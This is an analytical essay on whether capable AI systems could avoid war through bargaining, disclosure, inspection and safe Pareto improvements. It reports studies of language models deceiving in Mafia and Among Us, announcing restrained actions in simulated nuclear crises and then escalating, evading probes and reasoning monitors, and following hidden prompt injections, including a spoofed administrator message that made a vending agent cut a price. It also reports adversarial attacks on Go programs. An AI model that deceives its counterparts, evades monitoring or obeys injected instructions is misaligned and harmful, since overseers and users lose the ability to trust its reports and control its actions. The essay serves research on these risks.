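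If x is really 5, both sides know that peace is worth about twice as much as a successful first strike, yet both strike, even if their estimates are off by only a thousandth of a unit. Making the estimates ten times more accurate wouldn't help, because B's estimate would still be about as likely to be above A's as below it. Misperception causes the war only in a weak sense, because neither side's error is large enough to matter on its own.

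Reducing the harm from a surprise attack helps to preserve peace. In this example, peace can survive only if x is less than the value of peace minus the extra loss from being caught by surprise, which is 10 − (20 − 10) = 0. If each side's forces could withstand a first strike well enough to reduce the loss from a surprise attack from 20 to 12, peace could survive for any x up to about 8. Chassang and Padró i Miquel found that larger arsenals on both sides always help to deter war if the payoffs are common knowledge, but can make peace either more or less stable when the sides' assessments differ slightly.

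### Near-common knowledge

Coordination doesn't always need common knowledge. In *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (1989), the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced certainty with a high probability, p. Two sides have common p-belief in a fact if each believes it with probability at least p, each believes with probability at least p that both do, and so on. When p is close enough to 1, the two sides can behave almost as they would with common knowledge.

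In the electronic mail example, standing down is worthwhile if the other system is more than two-thirds likely to stand down. A single message that arrives creates common 99 percent belief that conditions are safe and that B knows it. Endless confirmations don't create even common two-thirds belief, because whoever sent the last message thinks it probably didn't arrive. The chain of confirmations causes this problem, and engineers can design systems without one.

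A public signal that both sides observe together can avoid this problem. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about children who can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. Suppose two of them are muddy. Every child can already see at least one muddy forehead, but their father announces that at least one child is muddy and then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that their own forehead is muddy. At first nobody can. Each muddy child then reasons that the other would have answered yes if they had seen only clean foreheads, so both answer yes the second time. If the father had told each child the same thing in private, none of them would have worked out whether they were muddy.

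A trusted server could do something similar for AI systems. Halpern and Moses note that when processors share a memory and base their knowledge on its contents, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge. Two rivals would still read the server over separate links, but if each link works 99 percent of the time, a side that has read a message can be 99 percent sure that the other has read it too. Halpern and Moses show that practical systems cannot, strictly speaking, attain common knowledge, because they cannot guarantee exactly simultaneous action. But they can often guarantee that two actions will happen within a fixed time of each other, which is good enough unless one side could exploit the delay.

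The mutual inspection of copies described earlier, which Clifton also suggests, could help too. If the copies ran on one machine, they could have common knowledge of what they found, but the originals would still learn the result over a communication channel. As with cooperation by proof, a system can learn from inspection what a rival will do when conditions are safe, but not whether the rival has heard that they are safe now.

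Capable AI systems could probably use these methods to solve the electronic mail problem, perhaps better than governments can. The fear of surprise attack seems harder to remove, because the sides would need to publish honest estimates of x, and a side planning to strike would have a reason to publish a low one.

### Incompatible commitments

A public signal can coordinate two sides on an agreed deal, but they may want different deals. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) considers two AIs that can make fully credible commitments and have no private information, so neither of Fearon's causes of war applies. Each AI chooses a program to bargain for it. Before settling on a program, it can commit to part of it, think longer, or open or close a channel for learning about the other's commitments. Bargaining starts once each AI knows the other's final program. If one has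 locked in a demand for 50 percent and the other has locked in a demand for 70 percent, no agreement is possible, and each does what it committed to do if bargaining fails.

Each of these demands can be reasonable when the AI makes it. Suppose the dispute is over 100 units and a fight would leave each side with 20. B thinks there is an 80 percent chance that A will settle for 30. Locking in 70 gives B an average of 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60, while demanding 50 would get it only 50. A thinks there is a 90 percent chance that B will settle for 50. Locking in 50 gives A an average of 47, while settling for 30 would give it only 30. Each AI therefore locks in the demand it expects to do better with, and the resulting fight leaves both with 20.

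Better calibration might not prevent this. The game has one equilibrium in which A gets its 50 and another in which B gets its 70, but A and B prefer different ones. In a third equilibrium, A locks in 50 with probability 40 percent and B locks in 70 with probability two-thirds. Each AI then knows exactly how likely the other is to make each demand, and they still fight 27 percent of the time.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* does not assume that the AIs reach any equilibrium. DiGiovanni's follow-up, *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), explains why. B could avoid a fight by reading A's program on a trusted server before choosing its own. But A might expect B to be willing to adapt if it looks first, so A has a reason to write a program that demands more if B has looked. If looking would leave B with 30 units, and locking in a demand for 70 without looking would give it 60 on average, B may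 choose not to look. The same problem arises if B's program lowers its demand whenever the two demands conflict, because A's program can demand more from any program that does this.

The information that would prevent the fight is freely available, and B rationally chooses not to look at it. Greater capability could make the information easier for B to get without giving B more reason to look. The argument is weaker if A can't tell whether B has looked, so a server that kept no record of access might help. But A might still be able to tell by examining B's program for signs that B had adapted to A's demands.

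One objection is that rational agents would learn to predict each other from past behaviour, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. DiGiovanni replies that B's earlier decisions may have come from lower-stakes disputes and from beliefs that B has since revised, so it is unclear what A should infer from them. Another objection is that capable agents would all reason alike and therefore make compatible demands. He replies that two agents can accept the same theory of rational choice and still model a dispute differently or notice different evidence. He expects clusters of similar agents that can predict each other but not outsiders. He claims only that nothing guarantees successful coordination, not that failure is inevitable, and he doesn't estimate how often fights would result.

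Commitments also don't have to be all or nothing. A commenter on the bargaining model suggested that each side could destroy part of what the other takes, in proportion to how far its own demand goes unmet. This rule works well only when the demands are almost compatible. Two sides that both demand 51 percent would end up with 47 percent each, but if one demands 50 percent and the other 70, they would end up with 10 and 30.

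### Safe Pareto improvements

The main proposed remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the idea for players who delegate a game to representatives. They asked whether the players could give their representatives instructions that guarantee every player at least as high a payoff as telling the representatives to play as well as they can.

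DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two main kinds of safe Pareto improvement. In renegotiation, the agents keep their original demands but agree on a less destructive fallback in case the demands conflict. A would still demand 50 and B would still demand 70, but they would accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. They wouldn't need to agree on a fair division. The fallback can still be violent. In one example, an AI plans to trigger a doomsday device if its rival refuses its demand, and renegotiation leads both to attempt a takeover without the device.

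The other kind is a surrogate goal. A designs its successor to care slightly more about something that doesn't matter to A, such as preventing simulations of clouds, than about A's real goals. B can then threaten the successor at least as effectively by threatening to simulate clouds as by threatening real harm. The successor concedes as often as it would have otherwise, but if B carries out the threat, A loses nothing it originally cared about.

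*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to be willing to renegotiate. Renegotiation then guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. If the possible deals between A and B range from 50–50 to 30–70, A gets at least 30 and B gets at least 50, which is what each would have got by accepting the other's demand. Conflicting demands then waste at most 20 units instead of 60. The paper also proves that renegotiation cannot guarantee more than these minimum payoffs.

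When failing to agree does less harm, the parties may demand more. In this example, B would lose nothing by demanding 70, because it would get at least 50 even if A refused. A therefore has reason to take part only if doing so doesn't lead B to demand more. DiGiovanni calls this condition participation independence. A stricter version requires B to make the same demand it would have made if it had known in advance that A wouldn't take part. Researchers have not settled which version is necessary.

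Another obstacle is that the two sides might insist on different fallbacks, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. A side might also refuse to take part because it expects to gain by signalling aggressiveness, according to a post summarised in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* (2026). The 2024 proof also assumes that the players commit independently and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents. DiGiovanni now thinks that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking, because it offers the fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study safe Pareto improvements that rely on promises whose violation others can detect afterwards. This approach may suit systems that cannot read each other's code.

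DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any special effort, but warns that people or early AIs might rule them out by accident. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, so that it doesn't acquire harmful goals. But if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests making an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human.

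## Whether detection or concealment gains more from capability

Most of the remedies described so far require each side to learn facts about the other, such as what its program contains or how strong its army is. In an online discussion of how easily AI systems might coordinate, one commenter doubted that greater intelligence would help, because it might improve the ability to deceive as fast as the ability to detect deception.

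### Uncertainty that states create on purpose

A state can create private information. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that begin with no secrets, invest in their armed forces and then bargain. In a large class of such models, states have a reason to keep each other uncertain about how well armed they are, even though this creates a risk of war.

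In a simplified example, A and B dispute 100 units, and only A can arm. B makes a single offer, and war would cost each side 10 units. An unarmed A would win with probability 0.3, so it expects 20 units from war. A can secretly spend 10 units on arms that raise this probability to 0.6. It would then expect 50 units from war, not counting what it spent on arms.

If B were sure that A had armed, B would offer 50, but A could then get the same offer without arming and save 10 units. If B were sure that A had not armed, B would offer 20, but A could then get 50 − 10 = 40 by arming and fighting. In the game's only equilibrium, therefore, both sides randomize. A arms 60 percent of the time, and B offers 50 two-thirds of the time and 20 otherwise. War follows when A has armed and B offers 20, which happens 20 percent of the time.

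B's belief about A is perfectly calibrated, and thinking harder about A's interests wouldn't help, because A's choice is random. Spying would help. Suppose B's intelligence service sometimes detects A's arms and never raises a false alarm:

| Chance that B detects A's arms | How often A arms | How often war follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 20% |
| 50% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 94% | 3% |

Better detection makes war rarer, even though A arms more often. The risk of war depends on how often B misses the arms. If B's sensors and A's camouflage improve together, so that B still misses the arms half the time, the risk stays at 12.5 percent however capable both sides become.

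### When silence gives a secret away

Once A has armed, it could show B the arms. B would then offer 50, and there would be no war. When proof is reliable and easy to provide, such disclosure can spread until nobody has any secrets left.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 25, 50 or 75 percent, all equally likely, and A can prove which is true. Each side again loses 10 if they fight. B always offers A a share equal to B's estimate of A's chance of winning.

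1. If A never proves anything, B offers the average, 50. A strong A expects 65 from war, so it would fight. But it does even better by proving its strength and receiving 75.
2. Silence now means that A is weak or middling, so B offers a silent A only 37.5. A middling A expects 40 from war, but it can get 50 by proving its strength.
3. Silence now means that A is weak, so B offers 25, and a weak A accepts.

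Economists call this unraveling. It prevents war here even though a weak A would have preferred everyone to stay silent. It can fail for several reasons:

- Proving strength may reduce it. If showing its forces let B prepare, and this cut a strong A's chance of winning from 75 to 60 percent, A would get 60 by showing them and 65 by fighting. Japan had this problem with its war plans in 1904. A cyberattack that relies on an unknown software flaw is an extreme case, because B can fix the flaw once it knows about it. Conditional disclosure would help only if B could bind itself not to do so.
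- B may not know whether A has any proof to show. If A has proof only half the time, silence is no longer a clear sign of weakness, and B offers a silent A about 44. A strong A without proof then fights, which happens one time in six.
- B may fail to work out what A's silence means. This problem should shrink as B becomes more capable.

More capable systems may be better at producing proof, but their most valuable advantages may also be the ones that disclosure would destroy.

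### Hiding and finding in war

Military analysts disagree about whether new technology favours detection or concealment. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors, more computing power and more accurate weapons were making nuclear forces much easier to find and destroy. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI would favour deception. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) had already contrasted the promise of a complete view of the battlefield with AI's usefulness for misdirection.

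Predictions that hiding will become impossible have a poor record. According to War on the Rocks, the American admiral Bill Owens predicted at the turn of the century that commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone." Two decades of progress in information technology did not achieve this. This suggests that better sensors alone are not enough, though it doesn't show that AI will fail too.

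Decoys help explain why. Suppose a country has 10 mobile missile launchers and 90 convincing decoys, and an attacker's software classifies each object correctly 95 percent of the time. The software will identify about 14 objects as launchers, of which 9 or 10 will be real, so the attacker has far fewer targets than the original 100. But if the errors are independent, there is still a 40 percent chance that the software misses at least one real launcher, and a single surviving launcher may be enough for retaliation. Raising the accuracy to 99 percent would reduce that chance to about 10 percent, but the defender could also use AI to make better decoys, which could lower the accuracy again.

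*Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, an Australian defence paper, says AI is very good at finding things but warns that opponents can fool it. In a RAND assessment, which they call preliminary, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) treated hiding versus finding as one of four military competitions that AI could reshape. Geist co-wrote the RAND report, so it is not fully independent of his book.

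Locating forces is also different from judging how strong they are. Two states might each know exactly how many launchers the other has without knowing where they are. They could then agree on each side's odds in a war, while neither could disarm the other by surprise. If finding forces became much easier than hiding them, each side would have better information but also more reason to strike first. Better detection is therefore most helpful when it reveals a rival's strength and intentions without exposing its forces to attack.

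### Language models that deceive and detect

Social deduction games, in which some players have secret roles and lie about them, let researchers test concealment and detection in the same models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used a text version of the computer game *Among Us*. In their version, two impostors try to kill five crewmates without being caught. The crewmates win by completing a set of tasks or by voting out both impostors.

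Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models and rated each model separately as an impostor and as a crewmate. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were much better impostors than the others, but smaller and simpler models played the crewmate role about as well. Newer models were also better at deception, with no matching trend in detection. The researchers show the difference in charts but do not give a single figure for it.

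The crewmate rating is an imperfect measure of detection because crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone. An impostor must also choose its victims and movements well, so some of the improvement may come from better planning.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in Mafia, a game played mostly through conversation, with one mafia member hidden among five villagers. Detection and concealment both improved roughly in line with a model's general ability, but detection improved more steeply. In debates, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. When one model hid a flaw in a computer program and another looked for it, the hiding side gained more from capability because more capable models more often produced a flaw that worked. The working flaws were no harder to spot.

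So which skill improves faster seems to depend on the task. *WOLF* (2025) reviews several earlier studies in which language models lied convincingly but were poor at noticing lies. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 Mafia games between copies of GPT-4o with 28 games between people. An automated detector identified the mafia less accurately in the AI games. But a low detection score in one generation of models doesn't show how the gap between deception and detection will change in later ones.

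Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduced Mafia to a contest between three players. A detective knows who the mafioso is and tries to convince a villager, while the mafioso denies it. Costa and Vicente ran 14,000 games with 10 models and found that a simple formula predicted the results well:

log-odds that the mafioso wins = v × (m − d)

Here m measures how well the mafioso deceives, d how well the detective gets the truth across, and v how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If m and d rise by the same amount, the mafioso wins as often as before. A higher v makes the villager more likely to believe the truth only if the detective is more convincing than the mafioso. If the mafioso is more convincing, a higher v makes the villager easier to fool.

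Larger models had no consistent advantage. The small model Grok 3 Mini identified the mafioso 85.7 percent of the time, while the much more powerful Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6 percent of the time, about chance. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 told the detective that revealing its role so early was a big risk, said it was leaning towards believing the detective, and then voted against it. When Llama 3.1 8B played the detective, it kept its role hidden in 69.9 percent of games. Unraveling assumes that a side with useful proof will present it and that the other side will respond sensibly, but some of these models did neither.

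Deception isn't always effective, either. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of 1,100 games of Among Us, found that models mostly equivocated instead of lying outright, and that this rarely helped them win. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that rewarding models for winning did not consistently improve their play across games.

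A model's skill at deception is also separate from how often it deceives. *DecepEval* (2026) tested models with and without an inducement to deceive. When given an inducement, stronger models generally deceived less in tasks that involved using software tools, but showed a weak tendency to deceive more in coding tasks. Models of similar ability from different developers behaved differently, so it is hard to infer from a rival's capability whether it is lying.

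### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested deception and prediction in a setting closer to war. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, but Payne scored them on a scale where 0 meant returning to the starting position, 125 meant nuclear threats and alerts, 450 meant using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out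 nuclear war. Accidents sometimes made a nuclear-level action more extreme than the model had chosen, and only that model knew the escalation was unintended.

In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions missed by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to predict too much restraint and Gemini too little. Claude had almost no bias, so correcting for bias would hardly have improved its forecasts. When the models underestimated an opponent, their errors were larger, averaging 135 to 179 points.

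Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude's reliability depended on the stakes:

| Level of Claude's action | Matched its announcement | Less aggressive | More aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Claude's opponents could see this pattern in the record of earlier turns, but Payne found that they did not adapt to it, so concealment succeeded even though no evidence was hidden.

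Deadlines caused worse misjudgments. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models, often because it held back while its opponents escalated. With a deadline, it won six of eight. In one game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude had relied on evidence that was accurate for the earlier turns, but the situation had since changed.

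Some of the surprises were less deceptive than they looked. In another game, GPT-5.2 held back for most of 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on the last one, while Gemini expected only conventional fighting. But GPT-5.2 had announced exactly the level of action it chose, and an accident then escalated that action to all-out nuclear war. Gemini couldn't have used the announcement, because each side saw the other's announcements only after both had moved.

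At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of accidents and once because Gemini chose it. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

These results don't show how often better predictions would have prevented a war. In Payne's scoring, one side's gain was the other's loss, so there was no bargaining range, and a model that predicted its opponent perfectly might just have won sooner. Payne also warns that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings with statistical confidence, and that the effect of a deadline is hard to separate from the other details of each scenario. With only one model from each developer, the games can't show whether deception or detection improves faster as models become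 more capable.

### Looking inside a rival

The best argument for detection is that AI systems could be much easier to inspect than people. A government cannot read a foreign leader's mind, but it might be able to examine a copy of a rival's AI system and run it through thousands of simulated disputes. If the copy accepted every offer above 40 units and fought when offered less, the government would learn the rival's resolve directly.

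Researchers can also look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. A linear probe is a simple statistical test that learns from examples which patterns of activity accompany dishonest text. AUROC, a common measure of a probe's accuracy, is the probability that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that probes trained on other material scored between 0.95 and 0.99 at detecting deception in Among Us. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes can also catch deception that a model does not put into words.

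A lie detector can score well overall and still miss many lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. At a false alarm rate of 2 percent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 percent of the cases in which a model had falsified something. At a rate of 1 percent, it caught 18.9 percent. Even the 2 percent rate could be too high for diplomacy. If false alarms were independent, an honest negotiation of 50 turns would have a 64 percent chance of at least one, and a false accusation of lying could itself start a conflict.

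*AgentDecept* took a record of Gemini's actions, replayed it through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied a probe to the second model's activity. The probe therefore did not need access to Gemini's inner workings. A rival could use this method without permission to inspect the other side's system, but would still need a detailed record of that system's behaviour.

It is also unclear whether such methods will keep working as models improve. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso leave open whether simple probes could still detect models that were better at deception. Developers can also monitor the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

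Inspecting a rival's system directly requires the rival's consent and a genuine copy of the system. The copy might behave differently if it detected that it was being tested, and its code wouldn't reveal weapons that the system has no information about. Unraveling could push honest sides to accept an easy, safe inspection, but they might still refuse one that exposed a weak point, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example.

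## Inputs built to mislead a capable system

A rival that receives a copy of an AI system for inspection could also search for inputs that make it fail. Such adversarial inputs can exist even for a system that almost never makes mistakes in ordinary use.

### Average-case and worst-case error

Average-case error is how often a system is wrong on the inputs it normally receives, while worst-case error is how badly it does on the input an opponent would choose.

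Suppose a warning system mistakes one in a million ordinary sensor readings for an attack. If it takes a thousand readings a day, it raises a false alarm about once every three years. But an opponent with a copy of the system could test a thousand readings a second, and would need about 17 minutes on average to find one that causes a false alarm. If the system always responds to that reading the same way, the opponent can use it to cause a false alarm every time.

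Making the system a thousand times more accurate would extend this random search to about 12 days. A search that uses each failed attempt to choose the next could be much quicker. Some inputs that cause failures may also be so strange that they never occur by accident, so a perfect record in ordinary use would not rule them out.

### A Go program that lost to a weak player

In 2022, KataGo was the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. It had learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could test how KataGo's neural network responded to any position but had no access to the network's internal numbers.

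The first adversary trained against the Go program KataGo won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo did not look ahead, by tricking it into ending the game too early. After this trick was blocked, a second adversary learned to capture a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. It won more than 97 percent of games when KataGo played at a superhuman level, and training it took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the second adversary won 72 percent of games.

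The adversary lost to amateurs, so it was not good at Go in general. Human experts also learned to use the ring strategy without a computer's help and consistently beat several superhuman programs with it.

KataGo's losses weaken the earlier argument that rivals can judge the odds from past results without predicting each other's moves. Its record against ordinary opponents would have made it the overwhelming favourite against a player that loses to amateurs, yet it lost almost every game to that player. A side that had secretly found a similar weakness in a rival's military AI could expect to win a war that the rival also expected to win. Revealing the weakness to prove the advantage could let the rival fix it, as with an unknown software flaw.

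### Attempts to defend the program

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun, was to train KataGo on positions from the ring attack. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other. The third was a new Go program with a different kind of neural network.

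| Defence | Original attack's win rate | Newly trained attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | – |
| Training on positions from the attack | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few percent at most | 90% |
| Different kind of network | 2.5% | 78% |

The tests used different amounts of search, so the rows are not exactly comparable. But every defence worked well against the original attack and failed against a new one. The new attack in the second row needed only 8 percent of the computing power used for the defence. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring strategy, which novices can easily learn to resist.

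In the nine-round contest, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them once they were known. The attacker still won because it could train against the finished defence.

The same cycle appears in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), where AI agents defended a humanoid robot and attacked it, partly by feeding it false sensor readings. Defences fixed particular failures, and later attacks targeted those defences. Attacks that had stopped an undefended robot also stopped a defended one in 79 of 90 runs.

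### Whether larger models are harder to fool

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained language models of many sizes to classify text, then used automated attacks to try to make them misclassify it. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and less than 20 percent of the time against one with about 12 billion. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

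Training on examples of attacks was more reliable. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attacks' success rate from above 90 percent to below 20. Howe and colleagues then compared what each side had to spend to keep the success rate at 2 percent. The relationship was roughly:

attacker's computing power = k × (defender's computing power)^s

For every model size studied, s was below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender that used four times as many resources would force the attacker to use only twice as many. The attacker therefore gains when both sides double their resources. But larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and if that trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could take more resources than defending it.

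A defence may achieve little if it makes only some attacks harder. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the computing power needed to make models comply with harmful requests half the time. Between models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the computing power needed rose 20-fold for the most demanding attack but only 2.8-fold for the least demanding. Some of the increase came from running a larger model. An attacker would presumably choose the least demanding method, so the 20-fold increase offers little protection.

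*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of guaranteed defences, makes the related point that an attacker needs to find only one undefended route. Even if each route is unlikely to be left open, the chance that at least one is open grows with the number of routes, just as the chance of a false alarm grows over a long negotiation.

### Instructions hidden in data

An AI agent carries out tasks using tools such as email and a web browser, so it reads material that an opponent may have written. In indirect prompt injection, the opponent hides instructions in that material, and the agent follows them instead of its user's.

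*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep this out of its reply to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. The competition let attackers see the agent's conversation before writing their instructions, so real attacks of this kind would probably succeed less often.

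*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which attackers had success rates near 100 percent but did not have to hide what they had done.

Capability did not reliably predict resistance to attack in these tests. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak correlation between the two that was not statistically significant, although the more capable Claude models did resist better than the less capable ones. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised 26.3 percent of runs with GPT-5 and 8.4 percent with the smaller GPT-5-Nano, compared with an average of 19.6 percent across all models.

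Training a model against such attacks can help a great deal. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model against a varied group of defending models and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In scenarios from the public competition, the attacking model succeeded in fewer than 4 percent of its attempts against GPT-5.6. Training the attacker took about as much computing power as the final training stage of OpenAI's recent main models and was the largest published training run for safety. Wallace and colleagues still consider the problem "far from solved".

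Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested what happens when attackers and defenders both improve. They had groups of AI agents search for hidden instructions that would make a model take an unrelated action. The table gives the percentage of 100 scenarios in which the defending model withstood 150 attempts.

| Defender | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: same model as defender | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
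|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 17 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 87 |

Every defender did worse against the strongest attacker. But when the attacker and defender were the same model, resistance rose from 17 percent for the oldest model to 87 percent for the newest. This is evidence that equal progress on both sides can lower the error rate. Capability alone may not be enough, though. Kimi K3 withstood Gemini 4 Argon in only 5 percent of scenarios and GLM-5.3 in only 1 percent, although both also do well on standard tests of ability.

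Even Gemini 4 Argon's resistance fell to 66 percent when the attacker could make up to 320 attempts. The complete products might resist harmful instructions better, because Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the safeguards that normally surround the Gemini models, and most of the unrelated actions were harmless.

Attackers also did better when they could read the defender's reasoning. With Gemini 3.8 Flash on both sides, resistance fell from 73 to 61 percent. Openness that would help a rival verify a system's intentions may therefore also help the rival attack it.

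### A planted sign of attack

An opponent could use an adversarial input to make one side believe that another is attacking. For example, a third party that would benefit from a war between A and B could plant a false sign that B has launched missiles. B might also plant one, to make A respond first and look like the aggressor. In either case, if A retaliates, its misperception will have caused the war.

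Wallace and colleagues demonstrated a small version of this deception on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Their attacking model practised on a simulation, then sent the real agent a message with false details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. *RIPA* (2026) reports that false content could also reach AI-controlled robots through their sensors, and that every type of attack tested fooled a model with 70 billion parameters. A military warning system would presumably be better protected, but its opponents would also have larger budgets.

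The possibility of planted signals also makes genuine warnings less useful. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million readings come from real attacks. A's system detects 99 of them and raises about 10 false alarms by accident, so an alarm is 91 percent likely to be real. If a third party adds 1,000 convincing fakes, the likelihood falls to 9 percent. If A doesn't know about the fakes, it will be far too confident that B is attacking when an alarm sounds. If A does know, it will have good reason to doubt even a real warning, which could tempt B to attack.

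### Defences and their costs

Independent sensors make a false signal harder to plant. Suppose a fake has a 1 percent chance of fooling each sensor, and each sensor detects 95 percent of real attacks:

| Rule for raising the alarm | Chance that a fake succeeds | Chance of missing a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 5% |
| All three sensors agree | 0.0001% | 14% |
| Any two of three agree | 0.03% | 0.7% |

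Requiring two of three sensors to agree reduces both kinds of error, but A has to pay for three sensors. The sensors also have to fail independently. If all three use the same image-recognition software, one fake might fool them all.

A can also cross-check a warning before acting on it. *AutoDojo* (2026), a set of tests for defences against hidden instructions, found that the strongest defences restricted which sources could supply the details of an action. Defences that try to recognise malicious text are weaker because the attacker can adapt to them. A could similarly forbid its system to recommend retaliation unless the evidence came from approved sensors, but the system might then ignore a true warning from an unexpected source. Asking B directly is easy, but B would deny an attack either way, and proving its innocence might expose its forces.

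Delaying an irreversible response gives A time to think and collect more evidence. The Go experiments suggest that thinking longer about the same evidence helps only sometimes. After the nine rounds of training, one new attack's win rate fell from 81 to 4 percent when KataGo searched eight times as much. Another attack still won 42 percent of games when KataGo searched 16 times more than that. New evidence could help more, since a false report of missiles becomes much less believable once none arrive.

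Waiting is costly if the attack is real. If p is the chance that it is, A should wait when:

p × loss from waiting during a real attack < (1 − p) × loss from starting a needless war

At 9 percent, A should wait unless the loss from waiting would be more than about ten times the loss from a needless war, and at 91 percent, only if it would be less than about a tenth. Forces that can survive a first strike make waiting safer, but they are expensive to build and maintain. A known policy of waiting also gives B a reason to plant false alarms before a real attack, so that A hesitates when it comes.

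## Situations without precedent and capabilities never tested

The rule for deciding whether to wait depends on p, the chance that an alarm is real. In the earlier example, A could calculate p because it knew that 100 of every 10 million readings came from real attacks. No government has such a record for a weapon that nobody has used. Sceptics of the no-war view argue that better reasoning cannot remove this kind of uncertainty, because the evidence needed to do so does not exist.

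In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. A casino faces risk, and an insurer with records of a million drivers faces something close to it. A government wondering whether a new cyberweapon would shut down a rival's power grid for an hour or a month faces uncertainty.

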